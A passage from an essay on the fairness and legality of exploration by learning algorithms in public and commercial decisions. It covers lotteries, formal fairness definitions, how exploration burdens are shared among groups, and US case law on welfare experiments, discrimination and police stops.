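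Even an equal lottery needs a justification. Samaha finds lotteries most attractive when people have equal claims to something indivisible, such as a seat in an overcrowded lifeboat. He cites Peter Stone, who defends the lottery as an impartial method when competing claims are equally strong. Equal chances matter less when those conditions don't hold. From 1960 to 1987, the US government distributed some oil and gas leases by lottery. Applicants had equal chances, but many winners could not drill and sold their leases to oil companies. Samaha finds it hard to see why the government didn't hold an auction, since it could then have spent the proceeds on people who needed help.

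### Lotteries held for information

Exploration often takes place without any scarcity. If programme A has room for everybody, the office could have satisfied every claim to it. If a teacher has thirty textbooks for thirty pupils but draws lots to decide who goes without, the pupil who loses has a real grievance despite her equal chance, because there was a book for her. In Broome's theory a chance is a substitute for the good, and people have no reason to settle for a substitute when they could have the good itself. His defence of lotteries therefore doesn't automatically apply to a lottery held for information.

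If a new programme has 50 places and 500 suitable jobseekers, the office has to turn most of them away. Allocating the places by lottery is fair on Broome's account, and it also lets the office learn by comparing winners with losers. The American government used the 1969 draft lottery to share out military service, and researchers later used it to study how service affected men's earnings.

A lottery is also easy to defend while nobody knows which programme is better. No jobseeker then has a stronger claim to A than to B, and Samaha notes that drawing lots is a sensible response when a decision-maker has no further reason to prefer one option. Thompson sampling typically starts with even odds, when the office is not denying anyone a programme it knows to be better, but this defence weakens as results favour A.

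After that, the office needs another argument, and the most promising one treats exploration as a burden to be shared. Some people have to try B for anyone to learn whether it works. Samaha describes unwanted burdens as the reverse of scarce benefits, and a lottery can spread them without making everyone suffer. For example, when a country needs only some of its young men to serve in the military, those with an equal claim to stay home can draw lots.

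The draft also shows the limit of this defence, since a fair lottery did not justify the Vietnam War. Similarly, the office's lottery explains why it picked this jobseeker and not the man behind her in the queue, but not why it picked anyone. To justify picking anyone, the office has to show that the information is worth having, that it could not get it from old records, and that it isn't picking more people than it needs. In the earlier example of 100,000 jobseekers, a constant ε of 0.1 fails the last condition, because it sends nearly nine times as many people to the worse programme as the Lai-Robbins benchmark.

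It also matters who is entered in the lottery. In the negative income tax experiments, the US government assigned random samples of households on welfare to the existing system or to one of several guaranteed incomes, to find out whether a guarantee would make people work less. Such a lottery gives poor households the same chances as one another but exposes richer households to none of the risk. Samaha sympathises with the aim but accepts that experimenting only on poor households is open to debate. He cites research finding that government trials tend to test proposals aimed at disadvantaged people.

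### Similar people, similar odds

Computer scientists have written formal versions of these principles, which an algorithm either satisfies or violates. In *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011), Dwork and colleagues require a system to give similar people similar odds. Someone first has to specify a distance between any two people, from 0 for those who are alike for the purpose of the decision up to 1. The system then has to satisfy

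D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

where d(x, y) is the distance between persons x and y, M(x) and M(y) are the probabilities with which they get each decision, and D is the statistical distance between those probabilities. With two programmes, D is just the difference between the two people's chances of A. If two jobseekers are at distance 0.1 and one has a 90% chance of A, the other must have at least an 80% chance.

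Exploration by equal lottery passes the test for identical people, since they are at distance 0 and have the same odds. It can also bring the odds of similar people closer together. Suppose a greedy system sends everyone with less than five years' work experience to programme A and everyone else to programme B. Two people just on either side of the line hardly differ, but their chances of getting A are 100% and 0%. Epsilon-greedy narrows these chances to 95% and 5%. Thompson sampling narrows the gap further, because the evidence barely favours either programme for people near the line, so their odds are close to even. But as results accumulate, fewer cases remain uncertain, and the odds change more abruptly at the line.

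UCB doesn't choose at random, so everyone's odds of getting A are either 100% or 0%. A single new result can send one jobseeker to B and the next, with an identical file, to A. Whether this breaks the rule depends on whether the date of arrival counts as a relevant difference. Thompson sampling raises the same question in a milder form, because one result might move the odds only from 80% to 79%.

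It seems reasonable to count new evidence as relevant. A doctor who changes her prescriptions after reading a new trial does not wrong last month's patients. But UCB may have sent the earlier jobseeker to B only because few people had tried it, which is no reason to think it suited her. If so, her arrival date worked more like a lottery ticket. Samaha calls a rule "orthogonally random" if it has nothing to do with any proper basis for the decision, as when police search every nth passenger at a subway station. Such a rule can replace a lottery as long as nobody can foresee whom it will favour, and nobody can foresee this with UCB unless they have access to the record.

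This test depends on the distance between individuals, which is hard to specify. *Multi-disciplinary fairness considerations in machine learning for clinical trials* describes similarity between individuals as difficult to formalise even in well-studied settings. The test also places no limit on what anyone loses, so an office could pass it by sending everyone to a useless programme.

### Never favouring the worse candidate

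The second formal test suits decisions in which the arms are people. Unlike a loan applicant, a programme has no claims, so the employment office wrongs nobody by neglecting B as such. *Fairness in Learning* (Joseph, Kearns and colleagues, 2016) considers a lender that can fund one of k applicants in each round, each from a different group. The lender may give one applicant a better chance than another only if she really is the better prospect. The paper requires the lender, with high probability, to follow this rule in every round, including the early ones when it knows almost nothing.

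A lender that already knew every group's repayment rate could follow the rule by always choosing the best applicant, and would lose nothing. The lender loses by following the rule only while it is still learning those rates. As long as two groups might be equally good, favouring either one risks breaking the rule, so the lender has to give them equal chances until their confidence intervals, the ranges of plausible repayment rates, no longer overlap.

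These overlaps form chains. Suppose the plausible rates are 70–80% for group 1, 62–72% for group 2 and 55–65% for group 3. The lender can already tell that group 1 is better than group 3. But group 2 might be as good as group 1, so those two need equal chances, and the same is true of groups 3 and 2. All three therefore stay in the same equal lottery.

Joseph and colleagues measure the rule's effect on learning by how long the lender's average loss per round stays high. For UCB, this time is at most proportional to k, the number of groups. For any method that obeys the rule, it can be proportional to k³, so doubling the number of groups can make learning take eight times as long. The proof uses groups whose repayment rates are spread between a third and two-thirds, with neighbouring groups either equal or very close. The possible rates for a single group are only 1/(3k) apart, and telling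 apart two close rates takes a number of observations proportional to one over the gap squared, so each group needs about k² observations. The lender has to choose evenly at random among the k groups until it has those observations, which takes about k³ rounds. During that time about half its loans are repaid, although the best group repays at least two-thirds. Joseph and colleagues also give an algorithm that obeys the rule and needs no more than order k³ rounds, so no method that obeys the rule can improve on k³ growth in the worst case.

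When the system has more information about each applicant, the time it needs to learn depends on how that information predicts repayment. The time stays moderate if the relation is linear. But it can grow exponentially with the number of facts on the form if an applicant is a good risk only when several yes-or-no conditions all hold, such as having a degree, a clean driving record and no past default.

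Neither UCB nor Thompson sampling passes this test. UCB adds a bonus for uncertainty, so it can prefer a little-known applicant to a better one. If the evidence makes it 80% likely that one applicant is better, Thompson sampling gives her an 80% chance of being chosen and the other applicant 20%, and in about one such case in five it favours the wrong person. But a greedy lender, which always chooses whoever looks better, is wrong just as often and gives the other applicant no chance. The test therefore rules out favouring anyone on weak evidence, whether or not the lender is exploring, so it isn't an objection to exploration itself. A lender can pass only by holding an equal lottery for a long time. This harms the best applicants, whom the test seemed designed to protect, because each of them has only one chance in k until the lottery ends.

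*Group Fairness in Bandit Arm Selection* (Schumann, Lang and colleagues, 2020) compares groups instead of individuals. One version of its standard gives each group the same chance of selection, and another gives each a chance in proportion to its size. A lender could comply by picking a group at random and then the best applicant in it, but it would keep losing money if the best applicants were usually in one group. The paper's algorithm assumes that the groups are equally good on average, so it treats any recorded difference as measurement bias and corrects for it. If that assumption is wrong, the correction favours one group. These standards only govern how loans are shared out, so a group that gets its full share may still bear most of the burden of learning.

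### Arbitrary decisions

Someone can accept that her odds were equal and still object that the decision was arbitrary, because nothing about her explains it. Courts take this objection seriously in their own decisions. Samaha calls deciding a case by coin flip one of the most serious forms of judicial misconduct. Yet courts routinely assign cases to judges at random, and because judges differ in competence and ideology, the assignment determines some outcomes. A litigant still gets a judge who explains the ruling, whereas the jobseeker gets no reason that concerns her.

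Decisions made without a lottery can also be arbitrary. Jain and colleagues point out that many models may predict equally well overall but disagree about particular people. Adding or removing one other person's record from the training data can radically change someone's prediction. A lender may narrowly reject an applicant only because its developers happened to keep one model and not another. A greedy system then makes the same arbitrary decision about everyone like her.

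Being rejected by every decision-maker may be worse than being rejected arbitrarily. Jain and colleagues draw on work by Creel and Deborah Hellman about what happens when many decision-makers reject, or misjudge, the same people. More than 60% of Fortune 100 companies use hiring software from the same supplier. Suppose ten employers each interview a quarter of the applicants. If they all use the same ranking, three-quarters of the applicants get no interview anywhere. If each employer draws lots independently, that share falls to 0.75 to the tenth power, or about 6%. Employers would not want to choose everyone by lot, but lotteries among applicants near the cut-off may be enough. In one of Jain and colleagues' simulations with more than two decision-makers, such lotteries reduced the share of people whom everyone rejected by over 20% and lowered the quality of the choices by about 2%.

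Jain and colleagues also tested lotteries on Swiss unemployment records from 2003. They used the records of 78,294 people who had received no assistance, 44% of whom stayed out of work for at least a year. They then used models to try to pick the quarter most likely to stay out of work that long. Without a lottery, about 63% of the people picked did. Filling half of the places by lottery, among people on either side of the cut-off, lowered this share by only 0.8 percentage points.

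For a second lottery, Jain and colleagues trained each type of model eleven times on different samples of the data. People whom all eleven versions ranked in the top quarter got a place outright, and the others' odds depended on how many versions had ranked them there. With one type of model, this lottery decided 32% of the places and lowered performance by 0.2 points. With another, it decided 74% and lowered performance by 1.4 points. Performance here means how well the models found people who would stay unemployed, but an employment office would also want to know whom its help would benefit.

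Jain and colleagues want lotteries for fairness, but their lotteries would also produce information. They would choose at random among people for whom the models give no clear decision, and Thompson sampling would do much the same. An agency with scarce places could therefore explore near the cut-off with little loss and also use Broome's defence. UCB's choices overlap less with a fair lottery, because it favours unusual people for the information they provide, however strong or weak their claims are.

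Jain and colleagues acknowledge limits to this argument. They reject lotteries in criminal justice, where a defendant is owed a judgment on her own case rather than a comparison with other defendants. They also don't accept inconsistent decisions by human staff as a substitute for a designed lottery, because social biases often concentrate the bad outcomes on marginalised people.

If repeated exclusion is the main wrong, a single exploratory assignment is a minor matter, provided it doesn't affect how the person is treated later. But a borrower who defaults on an exploratory loan can end up with a bad credit record that every other lender sees.

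### Which groups pay

Groups can bear unequal burdens even when identical people face equal odds, because groups differ in size and in the options open to them. Raghavan and colleagues illustrate this with an app that recommends routes over two bridges. The majority, 95% of users, can reach only the top bridge. Of the minority, 95% can reach only the bottom bridge and 5% can use either.

The app uses a UCB method. With the majority present, it soon collects plenty of data on the top bridge, so when minority users can take either bridge, it sends them over the bottom one to learn more about it. If it served only the minority, it would have more data on the bottom bridge and would send those users over the top one. The majority's presence therefore harms the minority if the top bridge is faster and helps them if the bottom bridge is faster. Raghavan and colleagues prove that no algorithm can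 get the better result in both situations, because the data don't distinguish them reliably enough.

The harm in this example is real but tiny. The chance of a good trip differs between the two bridges by one over the square root of the number of users. With a million users, that difference is a thousandth, and only about 2,500 users have a choice, so the wrong bridge causes at most two or three extra bad trips in total. Baek and Farias call the example somewhat pathological because the gap between the bridges depends on how many users the designer expects. They find that with a fixed gap, another group's presence can't hurt in the long run. Raghavan and colleagues themselves show that the harm nearly disappears under a greedy system if users are varied enough.

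A more common problem is that one group explores and another benefits. Jung, Kannan and Lutz (2018), in *Quantifying the Burden of Exploration and the Unfairness of Free Riding*, model several decision-makers who face the same options. If one of them learns alone, her regret grows at least with the logarithm of time. A free rider who watches somebody else explore can keep her total regret below a fixed limit, however long she continues. This works if the other person has tried every option often enough, which standard methods ensure. If that person is learning well, the free rider needs to see only their choices, not the results, because a good learner ends up choosing the best option most of the time. If people's needs differ, she must know both the others' characteristics and their results.

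Free riding doesn't make the explorer worse off. An employment office that publishes its results places no fewer people in jobs when the next town copies them. It may still be unfair that the second town gets the results without any of the losses the first town took to learn them.

Within one system, the designer can decide how to divide the losses from exploring among the people it serves. Suppose an office serves 100,000 jobseekers, half of them older and half younger. The office knows that its best existing programme for older people gets 50% of them into work, and that its best one for younger people gets 60%. It also has a new course open to everyone. The course gets only 40% into work, but the office doesn't know that yet.

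The Lai-Robbins formula again gives a benchmark. If older people tested the course alone, about 572 of them would need to take it, and together they would lose 57.2 jobs. Younger people would need only about 142 participants, because 40% is easier to distinguish from 60% than from 50%. Each would give up twenty percentage points instead of ten, so together they would lose 28.4 jobs. If the office pools the results, 572 participants are enough for both groups, and it has to decide who they will be.

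| How the office divides the testing | Jobs lost, older | Jobs lost, younger | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each group tests the course separately | 57.2 | 28.4 | 85.6 |
| Lowest total loss | 57.2 | 0 | 57.2 |
| Nash bargaining | 50.1 | 14.2 | 64.3 |
| Equal losses | 38.1 | 38.1 | 76.2 |

Total loss is lowest if only older people take the course, because they have less to lose. Baek and Farias prove a general version of this for outcomes that follow a normal distribution. Under any policy with the lowest possible long-run regret, the group whose best option is worse than every other group's gets no benefit from pooling. In the example, older jobseekers lose as much as they would have alone, while younger ones learn from them without losing anything.

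UCB does this without being specifically programmed to. Its upper estimate for the new course rises slowly while nobody takes the course. Once the estimate passes 50%, the system sends an older jobseeker to the course, and the result usually lowers the estimate again. The estimate hardly ever reaches 60%, so younger people almost never have to take the course.

Baek and Farias propose dividing the burden of exploring as if the groups had bargained over it. Each group's gain is the number of jobs it saves compared with testing on its own, and the Nash bargaining solution maximizes the product of these gains. It is the only solution that meets four conditions: no group could gain more without another gaining less, groups in identical positions gain equally, changing the units of measurement doesn't change the result, and neither does removing an option the groups would not have chosen.

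In the example, 71 younger people take the course, half as many as if their group had tested it alone. Older people save 7.1 jobs and younger people save 14.2. The office loses 7.1 more jobs in total than under the plan that loses the fewest. When Baek and Farias applied the method to records of doses of warfarin, a blood thinner, it also balanced the gains between groups, with only a small increase in total regret.

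This division may still not be fair. The group with better prospects saves twice as many jobs because the bargain starts from what each group could achieve alone. If the office made both groups lose equally, younger people would do worse than they would alone, and in a real negotiation they would leave. But jobseekers at a public office are not negotiating and usually can't leave, so an official who thinks the worse-off group should come first has little reason to base the division on what each group could achieve alone.

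Leaving a group out to protect it would also be a mistake. International guidelines for medical research require that both burdens and benefits be distributed equitably. *Multi-disciplinary fairness considerations* gives the example of vaccine trials, which have historically excluded pregnant women to avoid harming the fetus. As a result, those women and their infants have often gone without protection against dangerous infections. In the table, younger people can safely skip the course only because older people's results also apply to them. If the course worked differently for younger people, the office would learn nothing about them from those results.

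### Paying for the system's calibration

Even if the lottery is equal and the groups share the burden fairly, a jobseeker may object that the office is using her to calibrate its system. She came for help finding work, and she loses part of that help so that the system will make better decisions about other people.

The natural reply is that exploring benefits everyone over many decisions. In the earlier example, where the two programmes have success rates of 60% and 50%, a jobseeker who doesn't know her place in the queue has at most a 58% chance of finding work under a greedy system, because the system may lock in to the worse programme. With a constant ε of 0.1, her chance is about 59.5% once the office has learned which programme is better, and at the Lai-Robbins benchmark it is about 59.9%. She therefore has good reason to choose an office that explores, before she knows her place.

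Exploration affects jobseekers differently depending on when they arrive. The first arrivals gain nothing from what the office learns later, but they lose little from exploration, because at that stage an office that never explored would be guessing too. Later arrivals have a stronger complaint, since the office by then has evidence against one programme and may still send them to it. But they also benefit from the exploration done on earlier jobseekers, and it seems fair to expect something in return. This argument is weakest for the person who is actually sent to the worse programme. She had a 95% chance of benefiting from what the office had learned from others, but in her case the office set that knowledge aside.

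The reply works better for people who come back often, such as users of an exercise app, because equal chances then lead to roughly equal outcomes. Someone who faces only one draw can suffer a terrible loss even if people gain on average. Suppose a benefits agency stops payments to one claimant in 10,000, chosen at random, to find out who can manage without them. The savings might pay for better services, and before the draw every claimant might expect to gain on average. A family that then can't pay its rent would still have a strong complaint. There has to be some limit on what a single person can lose, even if everyone stands to gain in advance.

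An office can also reduce the inequality after the draw. Samaha mentions rotation as an alternative to a lottery, and the office could combine the two by offering A to anyone who is still out of work after B. It would learn less about the long-term difference between the programmes, because many of the people being compared would have attended both. But for most people who drew B, a bad draw would then mean a delay of some weeks. Rotation doesn't help a mortgage applicant who was refused if someone else has since bought the house.

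## What do equal-treatment laws allow?

If an American state office sends a jobseeker to the worse programme, the jobseeker can invoke the Fourteenth Amendment, which forbids states to deny anyone "the equal protection of the laws". But nearly every law treats some people differently from others, so courts require a strong justification only for some distinctions, including those based on race or sex and those that restrict a fundamental right such as voting. They judge most others by rational-basis review, a lenient test that allows any distinction that reasonably serves a legitimate purpose.

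The test stays lenient even when people's food and rent depend on the outcome. In *Dandridge v. Williams* (1970), large families challenged Maryland's cap on welfare grants, which left them with less per person than small families. The Supreme Court upheld the cap because the state could reasonably want to encourage work and to treat the working poor fairly compared with families on welfare. *Judicial Responsibility in Welfare Cases* (1974), a law journal comment, reports that later courts followed *Dandridge* and would not strike down a distinction in welfare unless it was wholly irrelevant to the state's aim.

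A person can also bring an equal-protection claim on her own, as a "class of one". In *Village of Willowbrook v. Olech* (2000), a village refused to connect a homeowner to the water supply unless she gave it rights over a 33-foot strip of her land, although it had asked her neighbours for only 15 feet. The Supreme Court let her sue because she alleged that the village had no rational reason for the difference. A jobseeker has a similar complaint if the employment office assigns her to a different programme from someone with an identical file. But the office does this to learn which programme works better, so her claim fails if courts accept learning as a legitimate purpose.

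### New York's work programmes

The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, accepted a welfare experiment in *Aguayo v. Richardson* (1973). New York had designed two compulsory work programmes for parents who received Aid to Families with Dependent Children (AFDC), then the main American welfare scheme for families. Federal law normally required a state to run AFDC on the same terms throughout the state. But section 1115 of the Social Security Act lets the responsible federal secretary waive such requirements for an experiment that is likely to promote the Act's aims. The secretary approved both programmes for one year.

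The larger one, the Public Service Work Opportunities Project, covered about 25% of the state's AFDC cases. Parents whom the state considered employable had to register with its employment service. If the service found neither a job nor training for a parent within thirty days, she had to work for a public body. She earned nothing beyond her welfare grant. The state set her hours by dividing the grant by an hourly wage, so a $200 monthly grant at $2 an hour would have meant 100 hours of work a month. Mothers of children under six were exempt, and nobody had to take part without satisfactory child care.

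The smaller programme, Incentives for Independence, covered about 2.5% of cases. It added a limited number of public jobs at full wages and changed how much of their earnings parents could keep. It also required fifteen-year-olds at school to do some paid community work, and parents of truants to accept counselling. A parent who refused to comply lost $66 a month.

Six mothers, the City of New York and seven welfare-rights organisations sued, objecting that parents had to work for their grants only because of where they lived. One of the mothers, Hyacinth Cadogan, had already spent a few mornings sorting books in the City Hall library. Earlier courts had allowed different rules for different counties if the counties differed in some relevant way. But AFDC was meant to support needy children, and a child in one county needed food as much as a child in another.

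*Judicial Responsibility in Welfare Cases* points out that the court judged the distinction by the purpose of the experiment, not the purpose of AFDC. Judge Henry Friendly wrote that finding out how to improve the welfare system is a legitimate purpose and that a controlled experiment serves it. On this approach, the state may treat parents in the trial differently from other parents, even if the two groups are alike, because it will learn from the comparison. Friendly added that the Constitution does not force a state to choose between doing nothing and acting everywhere at once, and that the programmes would pass even the somewhat stricter test that the Supreme Court seemed to be developing.

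The plaintiffs also asked why one programme needed 25% of cases when 2.5% was enough for the other. The court replied that the state could reasonably want a larger sample to test the basic programme than to test a variation on it. Beyond that, it declined to discuss the sample size or the choice of areas.

Friendly described the state's choice of places as "random but rational", but the state did not draw lots. The larger programme ran in fourteen welfare districts in New York City, two nearby counties, three upstate urban areas and six other counties. The smaller one ran in Bay Ridge in Brooklyn, suburban Rockland County and rural Franklin County. According to *Judicial Responsibility in Welfare Cases*, the state apparently wanted a mixture of urban, suburban and rural conditions. Two similar mothers in the same district therefore faced the same rules, whereas an employment office that explores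 treats similar people in the same waiting room differently.

The court's reasoning in *Aguayo* seems to cover that office too, although the court did not decide the point. A lottery among individuals makes a better experiment than a few hand-picked areas, because people in different areas may differ in ways that nobody has measured. If a state may accept a rough comparison between counties, there seems to be little reason to forbid a more reliable comparison between people.

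The court did block one part of the state's plans. A parent who refused a job could ask for a hearing, but if she lost, a statewide rule suspended her benefits for thirty days, even if she agreed to start work at once. The plaintiffs argued that a mother on welfare could not risk losing those benefits, so some mothers would accept jobs they had good grounds to refuse. The court considered the question serious and difficult, and ordered the state not to apply the suspension to either programme until the courts had finally decided whether the rule was valid. This objection concerned the right to a fair procedure, and would have been just as strong if the programmes had not been experiments.

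### What counts as an experiment

Rational-basis review left New York's officials almost free to design the trial as they liked, but the statute that allowed the waiver imposed further limits. The Second Circuit applied these leniently too, holding that a secretary may accept weaker evidence when approving a programme that is openly experimental and has a fixed end than when approving something irreversible, such as a highway through a park. New York asked for three years for its larger programme and got one, and any extension depended on an evaluation of the first nine months.

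A federal district court had already reached a similar result in *California Welfare Rights Organization v. Richardson* (1972). California tested whether small charges would stop patients on Medi-Cal, its health scheme for the poor, from seeking unnecessary care. Each month, it charged some of them one dollar for each of their first two doctor's visits and fifty cents for each of their first two prescriptions, up to three dollars in total. By the state's own figures, the patients on welfare could not afford that. They also argued that the experiment was bad science, because the state had never defined unnecessary care and so could not tell whether the charges reduced it.

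The court answered that an experiment, in the ordinary sense, is a trial that tests a proposition, and that officials may run one that yields only rough data. It also held that a failed project can promote the Act's aims by showing what to avoid. But it said a secretary would abuse his discretion by approving an experiment on an unreasonably large population or for an unreasonably long time, because at some point an experiment becomes a standard programme. The court did not say where that point lies, but it found California's trial limited enough, even though the trial affected hundreds of thousands of people for at least a year.

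California's welfare experiment in *Beno v. Shalala* (9th Cir. 1994) went too far. The state cut AFDC payments and let families keep more of what they earned, to find out whether this would encourage parents to work. The cut applied to about 826,000 families, or 2.4 million people, for five years. The state randomly chose 5,000 families to keep their old benefits and planned to compare them with 10,000 randomly chosen families whose benefits it had cut. It did not plan to study most of the other 800,000 or so. The cut also applied to parents too disabled to work and to households with no adult recipient, neither of which could respond to an incentive to work.

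For the families that the state did not study, the cut was not exploration, because nobody would learn anything from their results. California expected the project to save $420 million a year in public money, and the Ninth Circuit held that a cut made only to save money does not qualify for a waiver. The secretary had to judge whether the project would produce useful information, and to consider the danger to the people affected and whether the experiment needed to be so large.

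The court sent the case back because the record contained almost no evidence that the secretary had considered the plaintiffs' objections. It did not decide that the experiment itself was unlawful. The plaintiffs' lawyers had submitted a large file on the harm to children, and federal officials finished editing the terms of approval on the day they received it. In *Aguayo*, by contrast, New York had answered the objections in writing before the secretary approved the programmes. The judges in *Beno* also refused to consider the justification that a statewide cut would stop families from moving between counties to avoid it, which the state and the secretary had not given at the time.

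Judge Diarmuid O'Scannlain dissented. He thought the secretary had enough material on both sides and that a court should not presume she had ignored it. The majority's rule mainly requires paperwork from agencies that want to explore. An agency will probably satisfy it by writing down why it needs the experiment, why it needs that many people and what it makes of the objections.

MACPAC, which advises Congress on Medicaid, notes that states rarely used section 1115 for policy experiments for many years but began to seek waivers more often in 1994. None of these experiments could have gone ahead without a waiver or a similar power, because if a statute entitles everyone who qualifies to a benefit, an agency cannot withhold it from some of them for an experiment, however well designed.

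### Whether learning is a reason

The court in *Beno* applied the Administrative Procedure Act, which covers most decisions by American federal agencies and has courts set aside agency action that is "arbitrary" or "capricious". In the *State Farm* case (1983), the Supreme Court said that an agency breaks this rule if, for example, it entirely fails to consider an important aspect of the problem or gives an explanation that contradicts the evidence. States have their own versions of the rule. The courts in *Aguayo* and *Beno* agreed that learning can be a good reason for a programme, but whether it can be a good reason for the decision about one person is a separate question.

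Sometimes the legislature has answered that question. Henderson and colleagues list legal constraints on learning systems in public agencies, including an American statute that requires agencies to produce a statistically valid estimate of their improper payments. An agency that checks only the most suspicious-looking payments cannot easily produce one. If it also picks some payments at random, it can truthfully tell a recipient whose payment was picked this way that it checked her payment because the law requires a representative sample.

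Other rules do not allow that answer. Henderson and colleagues also cite a regulation that gives quick treatment to disability claims with a "high degree of probability" that the person is disabled. An official who puts a doubtful claim on the fast track to test the model is not applying that criterion. The problem is worse when an agency refuses or stops a benefit. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court required officials to hold a hearing before ending someone's welfare payments and to state the reasons and evidence for their decision. Wanting to learn what a recipient would do without the money is not evidence that she is ineligible, so it could not support the decision.

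The employment office can explain its decision more easily if the law lets it choose between programmes A and B for anyone who qualifies. It can tell the jobseeker that both programmes were open to her and that it assigns some people by lot to compare them. This explains the decision but includes nothing specific to her. A UCB system could give a reason that is specific to her, such as that few people with her work history have tried B. No court in these cases had to decide whether such an explanation is enough for an individual. It seems adequate when the two programmes are about equally promising, but much less so once the office has good evidence that B is worse for people like her.

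Some legal scholars want courts to be more willing to accept experiments by agencies. *Randomizing Law* (Abramowicz, Ayres and Listokin, 2011) argues that administrative law should accept agencies' decisions to randomise and perhaps defer more to policies that agencies adopt after an experiment. It proposes that agencies eventually publish a "randomization impact statement" to justify new policies. *Randomized Legal Experimentation* (Abramowicz, 2008) proposed that courts defer more to an agency that runs a randomised experiment than to one that adopts a policy without such evidence. These are proposals, and the judges in *Beno* showed no such deference. But the scholars have a point that an agency can also harm people by imposing an untested programme on everyone, possibly without anyone ever finding out.

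### When exploration uses race or sex

The law is much stricter if an office uses race to decide whom to explore on. Courts then apply strict scrutiny, so the government must show a compelling interest and use race no more than that interest requires. Few racial classifications pass this test. The standard for classifying people by sex is somewhat lower, but the government still needs an "exceedingly persuasive" justification.

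This is a problem for several methods described earlier, such as Baek and Farias's bargaining between groups, Komiyama and Noda's hiring subsidy, and the separate odds for men and women in Jordan. If an American agency used any of these methods by race, the policy would have to pass strict scrutiny. If an agency ignores race, one racial group may bear most of the burden of its exploration, and the obvious remedy is itself a racial classification.

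One court has accepted research as a compelling interest. In *Hunter v. Regents of the University of California* (1999), a divided Ninth Circuit upheld race-conscious admissions at an elementary school that the university in Los Angeles ran as a laboratory for research on urban education. The school considered race because researchers needed pupils who resembled those in city schools. The court might decide differently today. When the Supreme Court ended race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina in 2023, it objected that the universities' goals were too vague for courts to measure. The operator of an exploring system could at least state how much uncertainty it wanted to remove. But the Court named only two compelling interests that it had accepted outside higher education: remedying specific past discrimination and preventing imminent danger in prisons, such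 as a race riot.

The law treats a system that never sees anyone's race differently, even if its choices favour one racial group. In *Washington v. Davis* (1976), the Supreme Court held that a neutral rule does not face strict scrutiny merely because it affects races differently. The Court later explained that strict scrutiny applies only if the government chose the rule because of that effect. Suppose a UCB system gives a bonus to applicants with unusual careers, who are more often Black than other applicants. If the agency added the bonus to learn about unusual careers, rational-basis review applies. Even with the same code, strict scrutiny probably applies if the agency's internal messages show that it added the bonus to select more Black applicants.

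The Fourteenth Amendment binds only governments, so private companies may generally treat two identical customers differently at random unless a statute, such as a law on prices, forbids it. For hiring, the main federal statute is Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which forbids employers with at least fifteen workers to discriminate by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. In *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), the Supreme Court confirmed that members of majority groups can sue on the same terms as everyone else. Title VII also forbids employers to adjust the scores of employment tests by race or sex. If a hiring algorithm calculates its uncertainty bonus partly from an applicant's race, a rejected applicant could argue that this is such an adjustment. The Court has allowed some voluntary plans to correct a clear imbalance in a workforce, but an uncertainty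 bonus has a different purpose, which is to gather information.

Title VII also prohibits disparate impact, where a neutral practice disproportionately excludes a protected group, unless the employer shows that the practice is related to the job and necessary for the business. An employer that shows this can still lose if it refuses to adopt an alternative that would serve its needs and exclude fewer members of that group. Greedy systems are more vulnerable to this rule than exploring ones. In the hiring study by Li and colleagues, the UCB algorithm, which explores, selected far more Black and Hispanic applicants than the greedy one. An applicant rejected by a greedy system could point to the exploring system as the alternative the employer should have used.

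The federal government has turned against this kind of liability. In April 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to give its enforcement low priority, and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces Title VII, then stopped pursuing such cases. In December 2025, the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its rules for organisations that receive federal money. But Congress wrote the standard into Title VII in 1991, and only Congress can repeal it, so applicants can still sue. Some states also have their own rules.

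The position is less secure in lending. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to discriminate by race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status or age, or because an applicant receives public assistance. Its text does not mention disparate impact, and the Supreme Court has never decided whether the Act covers it. For decades, the federal regulation under the Act was written on the assumption that it does. In November 2025, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed a rule stating that it does not. Since 2024, courts have not had to defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute, so changing the regulation would not settle what the Act means. Mortgage borrowers can also sue under the Fair Housing Act, which the Supreme Court held in 2015 covers disparate impact.

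As an exception, the Act permits special-purpose credit programmes for people who would otherwise not get credit or would get it on worse terms. An exploring lender could use such a programme to lend to a group about which it has little data. The Bureau's proposal would have stopped commercial lenders from selecting people for these programmes by race or sex.

A lender that chooses at random among similar applicants doesn't discriminate on any of the forbidden grounds, but it has to explain its refusals. The Act entitles a rejected applicant to the specific reasons for the decision, and the regulation doesn't let a lender just cite its internal policy. If a lender tests whether its model is too generous by refusing someone it would normally approve, the true reason for the refusal is the test, and few lenders would want to put that in a letter. A lender can avoid the problem by exploring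 only among people it would otherwise refuse, as Kilbertus and colleagues suggest. Those who still get no loan receive the ordinary reasons, although a fully accurate letter might also have to say that they were not chosen in a random draw.

### Stops and searches

When police or inspectors explore, they intrude on people who may have done nothing wrong. The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches and seizures, and a police stop counts as a seizure. In *Delaware v. Prouse* (1979), a patrolman pulled over a car to check the driver's papers, though he had seen no offence and nothing suspicious. He explained that he "saw the car in the area and wasn't answering any complaints". He smelled marijuana as he walked up to it, and an occupant faced prosecution.

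The U.S. Supreme Court ruled the stop unconstitutional. It objected to the "standardless and unconstrained discretion" of an officer who can stop anyone he likes, and it doubted that such stops did much for road safety. Without data to the contrary, it assumed that police would find more unlicensed drivers among people who commit traffic offences than among drivers in general. This argument for exploitation is probably correct, but because of selective labels, police who check only drivers who commit offences could never find out if the assumption was wrong.

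The Court left other methods open and suggested stopping all traffic at a roadblock. Justice Harry Blackmun wrote separately that stopping every tenth car should be acceptable too, since it intrudes on fewer people. Justice William Rehnquist dissented and mocked the idea that stopping everyone could be lawful when stopping a few was not. The majority reasoned that a roadblock frightens drivers less, because they can see others being stopped too, and that it leaves the officer no choice about whom to stop.

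In *Michigan Department of State Police v. Sitz* (1990), the Court upheld such a roadblock. Officers in Saginaw County had stopped all 126 vehicles that passed through a drunk-driving checkpoint in about 75 minutes. They delayed drivers by about 25 seconds on average and arrested two. The police followed guidelines for choosing sites and running the checkpoint. The Court held that officials who answer to the public may choose among reasonable methods, and it did not require proof that a checkpoint works better than the alternatives.

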